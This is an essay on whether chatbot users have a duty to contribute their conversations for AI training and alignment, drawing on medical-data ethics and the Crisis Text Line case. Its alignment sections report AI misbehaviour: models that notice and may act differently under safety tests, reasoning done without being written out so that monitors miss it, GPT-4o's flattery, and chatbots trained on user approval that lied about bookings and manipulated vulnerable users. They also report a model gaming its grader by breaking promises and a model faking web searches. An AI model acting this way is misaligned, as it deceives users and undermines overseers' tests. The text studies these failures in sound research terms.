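Doctors and ethicists have already partly extended the patient's duty to AI. In 2020 a group at Stanford argued that patients should contribute their records to the development of medical AI. In 2018 another group asked whether people also owe researchers what they type into social media and search engines.

### Medical records as a public good

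The radiologist David Larson and four colleagues wrote the Stanford proposal. According to *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, they reject both of the usual views about medical data, that patients own it and that hospitals do. They argue that once a hospital has used a scan to treat a patient, the scan has served its purpose and nobody owns it in the traditional sense. Researchers and AI developers should then be able to use it to benefit future patients.

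Larson told Borfitz (2020, *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*) that his group subscribed to Faden's framework. He reasoned that people have benefited from medical research for centuries, so they should not be able to withhold data that could help others. Hospitals would remove identifying details and combine many patients' records before sharing them. They wouldn't need each patient's consent, and patients might have no way to opt out.

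The proposal also sets strict rules for companies. They would have to identify themselves, not try to re-identify patients, and tell the hospital if they found a name left in the data, for instance on a necklace visible in a CT scan. Hospitals could charge a reasonable fee for access but could not sell data for profit or give one company exclusive use of it. Larson replied to people who distrust AI developers that society should write rules that make developers trustworthy and deny data to any company that won't follow those rules.

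Megan Doerr of Sage Bionetworks, an open-science organization, told Borfitz that she supported the proposal and shared the doubts it raised about opting out, which she thought would make the data more biased. But she wondered who would enforce the rules. Universities and hospitals have traditionally vouched for their researchers, so there is "someone to fine or sanction" when one misbehaves. Nobody plays that role for a larger and more varied group of users. She also said that scientists can't promise anyone privacy and should admit it.

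Larson and his colleagues say that researchers look "through" the data at anatomy and disease, not "at" the patient. This description fits software that learns to find tumors in scans. It fits a chatbot conversation less well, because the developer may want the model to learn from the user's own words, including how she asked about her father's medicine and what annoyed her about the reply.

### A duty to share and a duty to create

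Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues (2018) considered data from further outside the clinic in *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* Epidemiologists, who study how diseases spread through populations, have long used medical records without asking each patient, especially during outbreaks. Digital epidemiology adds data from outside medicine, such as posts about a fever or searches for symptoms.

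Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish two possible duties. A duty to share would require people to let researchers use existing data, while a duty to create would require them to produce new data, for example by joining a trial or reporting their symptoms online. Creating data usually takes more effort and can carry more risk, so it needs a stronger justification.

A program in Chicago shows the difference between a duty to share and a duty to create. From 2013 the city's health department searched Twitter for complaints of food poisoning, and staff replied to some of the people who posted them and invited them to file a report. At least 40 percent of the resulting inspections found violations of the health code. The department treated people as having a duty to share, because it searched their posts without asking, but not a duty to create, because it only invited them to file reports.

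A user shares existing data when she lets a company train on an old conversation, but she creates new data when she rates a reply, writes a better one or reports what happened after she followed the AI's advice. A single click takes so little effort that the distinction hardly matters, but it would matter if a company expected users to spend ten minutes a week comparing answers.

According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, the duty to share is strongest when a threat is immediate and the data will plausibly help, as in a deadly epidemic. It is weaker for research that might prevent disease years from now. They propose eight conditions for either duty:

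1. There is a strong public interest in preventing disease.
2. The person's data will plausibly help to prevent it.
3. The risks to her are minimal, and not much greater than if she stayed out.
4. Taking part requires little or no effort.
5. She broadly understands the public health purposes.
6. Researchers use as little identifiable data as they can.
7. If people might suffer stigma or other harm, researchers have consulted the affected community.
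8. Someone has a plan for repairing any harm.

They intend these conditions to guide discussion, not to serve as a checklist. Using the conditions, they find it plausible that people have a duty to share posts and searches when researchers are tracking infectious disease. But they think people who don't already use these sites have no duty to start, and that nobody has a duty to reveal their HIV status online. Even where a duty exists, they would let people refuse, and would allow legal compulsion only against an immediate and overwhelming threat. Barbara Prainsack, one of the five authors, had argued earlier with Alena Buyx that the public benefit of research does not create a duty to take part in it.

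The first condition is the hardest for an AI company to meet. Mittelstadt and colleagues rule out commercial interests as a basis for the duty and give targeted drug advertising as an example of research that would fail it. A company therefore has to name a public interest that its product serves and show that users' data would serve that interest too, rather than appeal to its own need for a better product.

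### The best case for the comparison

Both proposals keep a connection to health. In *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI*, Curcin, Delaney and colleagues also argue that learning health systems are a good setting for introducing and monitoring AI used in health and care. The claim that users of general-purpose chatbots have a duty to contribute their conversations is a reconstruction from arguments that these writers and others made about patients.

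The reconstruction is most convincing when it starts from the help chatbots already give. People ask them about symptoms, leases and divorces, and sometimes tell them things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. A company whose chatbot receives disclosures like hers from many people is doing part of a health system's work.

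An AI company also has plenty to learn. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. Developers can look for such failures with invented prompts, but real conversations may show them how people in distress write and which suggestions they ignore. If a company corrects the fault, everyone who later confides in its chatbot could benefit, much as patients benefit when doctors have set a drug's dose partly in light of earlier patients' falls.

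Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that people who once took their symptoms to a doctor now often look for advice online, so the clinic never creates the record that epidemiologists would have used. This strengthens the comparison, because if a man with a tremor would have owed future patients the notes from his appointment, it would be odd for him to owe them nothing merely because he described the tremor to a chatbot instead.

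One reply is that his duty to contribute the notes was always conditional. Faden and her colleagues made it depend on what clinicians and hospitals owed him, and a chatbot company may not owe him the same things.

### Comparing the obligations

The table lists the main tasks in Faden's framework, plus the review of learning projects, and shows for each what would make an AI company perform it.

| Task | Who is responsible in a learning health system | What binds an AI company |
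|---|---|---|
| Give the individual the best care | Clinicians, administrators, payers and purchasers | Its contract with the user and consumer law, but usually no professional duty |
| Respect clinicians' judgment | Researchers, administrators, payers and purchasers | No close counterpart, since users deal with the model directly |
| Review learning projects | Ethics boards, for whatever counts as research | Privacy law in some places, and any board it sets up itself |
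| Protect privacy and dignity | Everyone who provides, studies or pays for care | Privacy law and its own policies |
| Reduce unjust inequalities | Everyone who provides, studies or pays for care | Discrimination law in some settings, otherwise its own choice |
| Publish what it learns | Researchers and institutions | Mostly its own choice |
| Apply what it learns | Clinicians and institutions | Mostly competition for customers |

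The table is a little unfair to the companies because it compares a proposal, in the middle column, with roughly how things stand now, in the right-hand column. No law requires American hospitals to carry out the whole framework. Few do much to direct their research toward unjust inequalities, for example, so on that point the gap between hospitals and AI companies may be smaller than the table suggests.

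AI companies do differ from health systems in individual care and ethics review. A doctor has professional duties to her patient and can lose her license for neglecting them. Research at a hospital usually needs an ethics board's approval, but many companies have no such board to judge the risks of analyzing their users' data, as Eysenbach (2025) points out in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*.

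AI companies may be better than health systems at applying what they learn. Curcin and colleagues report that researchers build far more medical AI models than hospitals use routinely. A chatbot company can correct a fault for all its users in one update, and it will lose customers if it falls too far behind its rivals. The patient's duty depends on learning that improves care, so this counts in the companies' favor. But competition rewards only improvements that customers notice and want, and a model that flatters people may keep more subscribers than one that tells them to see a doctor.

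### Loyalty

Suppose a company wants to compare two replies to lonely users, a warm one that invites them to keep talking and one that encourages them to call a friend. The company might show each reply to half its users and keep whichever leads to more renewed subscriptions. A clinic couldn't choose between treatments this way, because its doctors have to care whether patients get better.

Under Faden's framework, patients have a duty to take part in learning only if it respects the obligations that protect them. A company that never took on those obligations therefore has little basis for asking its users to contribute.

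This objection doesn't have to defeat the argument. Larson and his colleagues would extend the hospital's ethical obligations to everyone who handles its data, and a legislature or a binding contract could impose similar obligations on those who handle chatbot data. The absence of loyalty therefore makes the duty conditional on such obligations. Until a company is bound by them, its users are like patients whose hospital stores their records carelessly, and on Faden's account those patients have no duty to contribute their records.

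### Profit

If nobody could owe data to a business, as some people will feel, many American patients would have no duty to contribute theirs, because much of health care is also a business. Faden and her colleagues wrote their framework for private hospitals and drug companies as well as public clinics. Even nonprofit hospitals treat records as a source of income. Borfitz reports that the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic earn sizable sums by selling data to Google, and that Google made a widely debated agreement with Ascension, a health system with 150 hospitals, to advance its work on AI.

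A critic could accept that conclusion, but Larson and his colleagues instead distinguish between kinds of profit. In their view, a company may earn money from the software it develops, provided that the profit comes from its own work and not from the data itself.

The distinction is easier to apply when the hospital holds the data and somebody else builds the software. A chatbot company does both, and its rivals can't use its conversations, so it is hard to tell how much of its income comes from its engineers' skill and how much from its exclusive access to those conversations. One test is whether its advantage would last if every competitor had the same data. If it wouldn't, the company is profiting from what users gave it, which Larson's framework would forbid.

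### Secrecy and competition

Faden and her colleagues want every institution to contribute information to a shared system, so that what one hospital learns helps patients elsewhere. An AI company may keep its conversations and findings secret. Secrecy undermines the argument that users are supporting a public good. It does less damage to the argument from reciprocity, because later users of the same chatbot still benefit, but it narrows the duty to helping one company's customers.

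Secrecy also makes it hard for users to know whether they have a duty. The second condition for digital epidemiology is that a person's data will plausibly help. A hospital can point to published studies to show this, but a user who knows only that sharing will "improve the model for everyone" can't tell whether her conversation about Parkinson's disease would add anything.

Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether companies also have duties to share data. A platform might refuse to give researchers its data because the data could embarrass it or help its competitors. They suggest that public health interests strong enough to override a person's privacy are by default strong enough to override a company's interest in secrecy, although they allow exceptions where the risks to the company are legitimate. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that says safety is important enough to oblige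 people to hand over intimate conversations would find it hard to explain why it should be allowed to keep the resulting safety findings from its rivals.

Competition also increases the number of conversations users have to contribute. Suppose five companies each need 100,000 conversations to teach a model to recognize questions about overdoses. They would need 500,000 if they worked separately but only 100,000 if they shared one collection, so four-fifths of the conversations would be needed only because the companies don't share. But pooling would mean more companies held copies of each conversation, and Doerr warns that "de-identified" data becomes easier to trace as more of it becomes available to cross-reference.

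Secrecy and competition don't rule out a duty for users to contribute, but together they suggest that any such duty mainly covers safety problems where companies are willing to share what they learn.

### Open-ended purposes

In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), Faden and her colleagues define a learning activity partly by its "targeted objective" of learning how to improve clinical practice or the systems that deliver care. Comparing two doses of a Parkinson's drug qualifies, and so does comparing two ways of scheduling appointments.

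Training a general-purpose model has no such target. A conversation that improves the model's medical answers may also help it write advertisements or replace a call center. A defender could say that general improvements help patients too, because a model that reasons better about contracts may also reason better about symptoms. But by similar reasoning, a hospital could use its records for anything that made its staff generally more capable.

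Of these differences, this one is the strongest reason to reject a broad duty. Reciprocity among patients explains why a sick person should help other sick people, but not why he should help a marketing department. A narrower duty could still hold if a company ran a separate project with a stated aim, such as connecting people in crisis with a human being, and used the conversations only for that.

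### Advertising

People have no duty to contribute their conversations for choosing advertisements, because that use serves someone else's sales and may work against the person who spoke. A woman who asks how to cope with her father's illness would have reason to object if she then saw advertisements for expensive supplements, even if no human had read her question.

A company whose chatbot carries advertisements could still ask users for data. The advertisements might fund free access for people who could not afford to pay, while the company kept conversations away from the system that selects the advertisements. Users have no duty to contribute conversations that are used for advertising, and the company must keep the others separate. Users would still need some way to check that it had done so.

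### The Crisis Text Line case

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, shows how intimate conversations held to help people can come to be used commercially. Since 2013 it has let people in crisis text with trained volunteers for free at any hour.

Crisis Text Line began to learn from these conversations early on. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), the technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of the board, explains that staff used past conversations to train volunteers. When too many people texted at once, software analyzed their first messages and moved those in the greatest physical danger to the front of the queue. In a 2015 talk that Eysenbach quotes, the cofounder Nancy Lublin said that if someone used the words "mg" and "rubber band", the system reported a 99 percent match for substance abuse and could show the volunteer three nearby drug clinics.

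The reasons boyd gives for using this data are close to Faden's. Texters might not reach out to "pay it forward for the next person in need," but their conversations had that effect, and boyd thought it would have been unethical not to use them to train volunteers. Still, boyd didn't pretend that texters had agreed to this, since people in crisis don't read terms of service.

The organization then opened its data to academic researchers and promised not to allow commercial use. Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, quotes a 2016 web page that made this promise with the words "Never ever ever." Reierson, a former volunteer who became a critic of the organization, found that the promise had disappeared by July 29, 2017. That November, a for-profit company called Loris.ai was formed. In January 2018 the company, which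 planned to build customer service software, received a license to use de-identified crisis conversations. Lublin was chief executive of both organizations.

According to boyd, the board had turned down insurers and others who wanted the data, but it still needed a steady income. It took a significant share in Loris, which some members hoped would one day help pay for the crisis line. Loris appealed to boyd because if it could teach many more people how to calm someone in distress, fewer might need a crisis line at all.

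In 2019, members of Crisis Text Line's ethics committee of outside experts helped write an admired paper on sharing such data with academics. The paper did not mention Loris, and Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published it, says the committee members were apparently not consulted about the company.

On January 28, 2022, Politico reported on the arrangement, and a member of the Federal Communications Commission demanded that it stop. Three days later, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data, adding that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. The board concluded that it had been wrong, and boyd wrote that, in hindsight, boyd would have voted the other way. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, Trujillo (2025), the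 organization's current chief executive, writes that the relationship had been open and public, that the organization never made money from identifiable information and that it received no financial gain from Loris. Neither account mentions any software that Loris had already built with the conversations.

The broken promise explains some of the anger, but probably not all of it. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing* dismisses the debate over anonymity as a distraction. It asks readers to imagine texting for help and learning that their conversation would help a for-profit subsidiary build a customer support tool. Someone might stop texting even if she believed that nobody could identify her. Eysenbach likewise thinks the "cardinal mistake" may have been to promise that no commercial company would ever get the data and then to assume that people who accepted academic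 research would also accept commercial use.

Reciprocity also no longer applies once the data goes to Loris. A texter whose volunteer had learned from earlier conversations might owe something to the next person in crisis. But she had received nothing from companies with angry customers. boyd hoped that calmer workplaces would lead to fewer crises, but that link was too uncertain to create an obligation.

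Most chatbot users, by contrast, presumably know that they are dealing with a business, so they are less likely to feel betrayed when it behaves like one. But the use that shocked people in 2022 is ordinary for a general-purpose model, which businesses can use for customer service and which may have been trained on conversations with people in despair. In the AI company's favor, the same model also answers later users who are in despair, which Loris's software was not designed to do.

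Crisis Text Line still learns from its conversations. Trujillo writes that it continues to share de-identified data with researchers, that ethics boards oversee both the researchers' projects and its own, and that texters can have their records deleted by texting DELETE. Contentsquare, an analytics company, completed its purchase of Loris in October 2025 and promised business leaders a deeper view of their customers (Contentsquare, 2025).

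## Do user conversations make AI systems better aligned?

Users have no duty to share conversations that do no good. The case for a duty to contribute to alignment therefore needs evidence that real conversations improve it and that developers couldn't get much the same improvement another way.

Conversations might help by exposing failures that developers never thought to test for. They also contain corrections that a model can learn from, and they come from a wider range of people than a company is likely to hire. In 2022 OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely around requests that customers had sent to its earlier models. People preferred the output of a small InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the customers mostly supplied questions, and most of the judgment behind that improvement came from about 40 paid contractors, who wrote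 sample answers and ranked the model's replies.

### Failures that testers miss

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for failures in past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. Language models pick out conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, judge whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and group similar cases. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

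One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without checking what the user meant or making a backup. The user discovered the mistake only after running the code and losing everything. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do. A third had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centered. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and, relying on outdated sources, insisted that there was no sign of a recent one nearby. Testers could invent any of these cases, but only if they thought of them first.

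A user's mood is a poor guide to harm done to other people. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave someone step-by-step advice on how to make a girl cry, and the search found it only because the user grew anxious about whether she would reply. In another, ChatGPT polished a plea for a gift card that may have been part of a romance scam. Sheahan calls that discovery fortunate because the search had picked up on the distress expressed in the plea. The search might have missed a scam message that expressed no distress.

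The search may also miss most other failures. Suppose mood worsens in 500 of every 10,000 conversations, and 2 percent of those contain a rule violation, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The search could find at most 10 violations and would miss the 95 in the other conversations. Still, a company that finds 10 problems it didn't know about has learned something without training a model on anyone's conversations.

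### Learning from complaints

Other researchers have trained models on what users say when a reply disappoints them. Much of this work uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for explicit permission to publish anonymized transcripts. Jin, Xu and colleagues found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) that in 26.5 percent of the messages, users tried again and gave some feedback on what they wanted. Only about 1 percent contained praise.

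Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to learn from such messages without asking anybody for a rating. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the complaint to the same model and calculate how likely it would now be to produce each token of its original reply. The signal for each token is

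log(probability given the complaint ÷ original probability).

If a user's reply lowers the probability of an unwanted word from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to use that word in similar situations. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely move, so training has almost no effect.

They tried this on four small models, using 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for containing feedback. They repeated the training on one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores, where higher is better.

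| What the test covers | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Math and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on general requests, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at math and coding. The users' reactions were what helped the model. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the chatbot's replies in the selected conversations, its score on general requests fell to 18.9. Older chatbots had written some of those replies, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

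Jin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message, then trained it to favor the rewrites. They tested it on conversations held back from training and used another language model to judge whether its replies were better than ChatGPT's originals. The Llama model won 32.5 percent of these comparisons before training and 52.0 percent afterward.

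But users' complaints account for only part of that gain. In a control experiment, the model answered the same requests again without seeing any feedback, and after training on those answers it won 46.3 percent. So about 14 of the 19.5 points came without the complaints, and adding them contributed about 6 more. As with InstructGPT, much of what users contributed was realistic questions.

The complaints also needed filtering, because some feedback was harmful or contradicted what the user had asked for earlier. Jin and colleagues report that training on rewritten replies improved the model's win rate by about 23 points with a quality filter, but by only 2.5 points without one.

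Both teams describe their work as alignment, but these tests mostly measure whether a reply follows instructions and suits the user, which is one part of alignment. A chatbot could improve on every row of the table and still flatter people or help them run scams. The studies show that users' conversations can make small models more helpful, but everyone in WildChat had agreed to take part, so they don't show that developers need conversations from people who would rather not share them.

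### Tests that models recognize

There is now a better reason to want real conversations, because a model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Developers usually test safety by giving the model invented situations, such as a chance to cheat without anyone noticing.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In 96 percent of cases in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or whether it behaved differently as a result.

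Anthropic's own audit suggests that models' awareness of being tested sometimes affected their choices. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed test transcripts, and a second model scored them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the scores linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without one, nobody can tell how much to discount a good test result.

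Using real conversations can make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take a recent ChatGPT conversation, remove the old model's last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. Software then checks the new reply for misbehavior. The messages came from a real user, so little about them suggests a test.

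The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests. It labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 27 percent of tests designed to elicit scheming, but in only 0.018 percent of real conversations.

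The project analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers replayed conversations with new models to forecast how often the models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. In 13 comparisons where the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. Replays would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

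The method still makes large errors. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that the calculator fault would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it appeared in 35.2. Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT, which better engineering might fix.

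Another weakness, which may be harder to repair, is that the software often relies on the reasoning a model writes down before it answers to catch deception. 凤凰网 reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. If models can do more reasoning without writing it down, checkers may miss more deception even when the conversation is real.

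Testing models on conversations is also much easier to justify than training on them. OpenAI could use the woman's question about a dangerous dose to check that its next model answers safely, without training the model on it. If she later changed her mind, the company could delete her conversation from the test set.

### When users reward the wrong thing

User data can also make a model less aligned. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

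OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and it acknowledged that users' ratings can favor agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because the company had changed several things at once, neither account shows how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

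Users' reactions misled OpenAI a second time when it was deciding whether to release the update. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company had no test specifically for flattery, so it went ahead. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would probably have made it more confident in its mistake. But OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of the full release, partly because of feedback from the wider group of users.

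Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already warned about this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, one chatbot learned to tell users that their tickets had been booked, or to talk them out of the trip. Another spoke with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and learned to encourage those who would reward it for agreeing.

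In the most worrying result, only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to such encouragement, but the chatbot learned to recognize them from hints in their background and manipulate them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An average satisfaction score would hardly reveal this. Adding safety training didn't remove much of the harmful behavior, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to screen out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

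The researchers decided in advance how these simulated users would respond, so the experiment can't show how often real users would reward manipulation. It does show that a few people's ratings can teach a model to treat those people badly. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 study, later worked on OpenAI's replay method, which uses conversations to check models without rewarding them for pleasing anyone. Sheahan's search has a similar safeguard, in that it uses a worsening mood to decide where to look but never as a training signal.

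Replacing users' ratings with automated ones doesn't solve the problem either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points while it was being trained to be more capable, without any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, leading one to believe that the software grading its work rewarded finishing the task and the other to believe that it rewarded honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise.

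Højmark and colleagues studied how a model responds to automated graders. A version from late in training broke a promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model's behavior came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded as training continued. The study did not examine thumbs-up buttons, but a model that learned to please users in the same way would be just as hard to trust when pleasing them conflicted with helping them.

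This weakens the case for a duty to rate replies more than the case for a duty to report errors. A user who reports that a chatbot called a dangerous dose safe gives the company a fact it can check. But someone who presses thumbs-up because a reply made her feel good may add to a training signal that harms more vulnerable users.

### What could take the place of users' conversations?

Paid raters, the most familiar alternative, agree to the work and needn't reveal anything about their own lives, but the material they work on may be too narrow. Jin and colleagues measured the variety of requests in several datasets, with higher scores meaning more variety. WildChat scored 0.865, while two widely used collections that raters had annotated scored 0.848 (HelpSteer2) and 0.751. HelpSteer2 comes close to WildChat, but most of its requests came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to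 share, so it combines volunteers' questions with paid judgments.

Raters are less able than users to say how things turned out. A rater reading the Excel macro might have approved it, because only the person who ran it found out what it did. A company could partly fix this by paying people to use its chatbot for their own work over several weeks and report what happened.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well real conversations supplied by volunteers can predict how often AI models misbehave. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations, from the WildChat dataset, with each of three models. Forecasts from WildChat differed from the true rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64 percent of the time, versus 50 percent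 for guessing.

That makes WildChat a weaker substitute, though the reason may be its age rather than its use of volunteers. Its conversations were two or three years old, from a time when people used chatbots differently. The recent conversations came only from people who hadn't turned off OpenAI's training setting, so the comparison can't show what the conversations of people who refused would have added. A new collection from volunteers might close much of the gap, and outsiders could use it, unlike a company's private logs. Sheahan and Carroll argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that governments and independent researchers need ways to test models under realistic conditions. Volunteers still differ from other users, and researchers would have to correct for that where they could.

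Synthetic data works best when somebody can check the answer. Jin and colleagues found no open dataset of people correcting a chatbot's mathematics, so they simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong. Training on these exchanges raised the Llama model's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. What a worried daughter needs to hear is harder to simulate, because the simulation can only reflect assumptions that come from its designers or another model.

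Simulations can become much more convincing when developers build them from real records. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's researchers simulated the files and services that a coding assistant would encounter. Another model then had to pick which of two sessions was real. At first it picked the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time, but this rose to 49.5 percent, about the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulation had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of how real tools had responded. The records came from OpenAI's own employees, and a company can ask its employees for such records before it asks its customers.

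Written principles can replace some human ratings. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which a model criticizes and revises its own replies according to a list of principles, and a model then judges which replies follow them best. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that principles could also help a model interpret users' feedback, so that it doesn't learn from people who reward evasive or misleading answers. But a model may not follow its written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released its flattering update. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but the 43 percent figure suggests that it often doesn't. Developers need some evidence of how models behave in practice, though it need not come from users who object.

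Public deliberation can help decide what the principles should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. This approach suits questions such as how far a chatbot should help someone hurt another person's feelings. User ratings are a poor way to settle that question because the person who would be hurt doesn't rate the response. However, deliberation wouldn't have uncovered the fault in the Excel macro.

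Finally, a company can analyze conversations in bulk without training on them, as OpenAI does when it groups failures or replays old chats. The replay study's published results contain only overall rates and comparisons, but software still has to read each conversation to produce them, so this doesn't satisfy a user who doesn't want their conversations read at all. For most alignment purposes, some mix of volunteers, paid work and written principles seems able to replace much of what users' conversations provide. The hardest things to replace are recent, ordinary conversations for testing new models, and reports of consequences that only the user saw.

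### What does one more person add?

Even if developers need a great many real conversations, they may not need any particular person's. How much she adds depends on how rare the problem is. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

OpenAI recorded the calculator fault in GPT-5.4 at a rate of about 35 in 100,000. At that rate, a million conversations would contain around 350 examples. Another 100 conversations from one person would add 0.035 of an example on average, too little for OpenAI to learn anything noticeable.

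At the other extreme, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test with a million conversations has about a 9.5 percent chance of including it, and another 100 conversations would raise that chance by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The researchers propose to look for such failures by oversampling risky situations and correcting for the distortion afterward, which should be far more efficient than asking everyone to contribute all their conversations.

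One person's conversations matter much more when few other contributors resemble her. Suppose a company has only 50 conversations in a small language, and its model makes a dangerous mistake about medicines in 1 percent of conversations in that language. There is a 39 percent chance that the mistake appears in those 50 conversations. If one more speaker contributes 100 conversations, the chance rises to 78 percent. The same reasoning applies to people who have rare diseases, work in unusual jobs, or rely on screen readers.

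This calculation treats each conversation as an independent sample, but one person's conversations tend to resemble one another. Jin and colleagues found that training on conversations from 1,268 people, who each contributed a few, produced a better model than training on the same amount of data from only 10 people. A company looking for variety should therefore gain more from a few conversations from each of many people than from one user's entire history.

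Most users of a widely used chatbot are closer to the version of the thousand-user example in which the first contributions produce nearly all of the benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues got measurable gains from 14,000 conversations, although larger models might need more. Replay testing also needs new conversations as people's habits change, but a rotating sample of willing users could provide them. The speaker of a small language has a stronger reason to contribute, but only if the company looks for and fixes mistakes in her language. Her conversations will make almost no difference if the company mixes them into a general pool and judges the model by its average score.

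### Can a company use conversations only for alignment?

Existing privacy settings don't let users share their conversations only for safety work. Whether companies could offer that choice depends on how they use the conversations.

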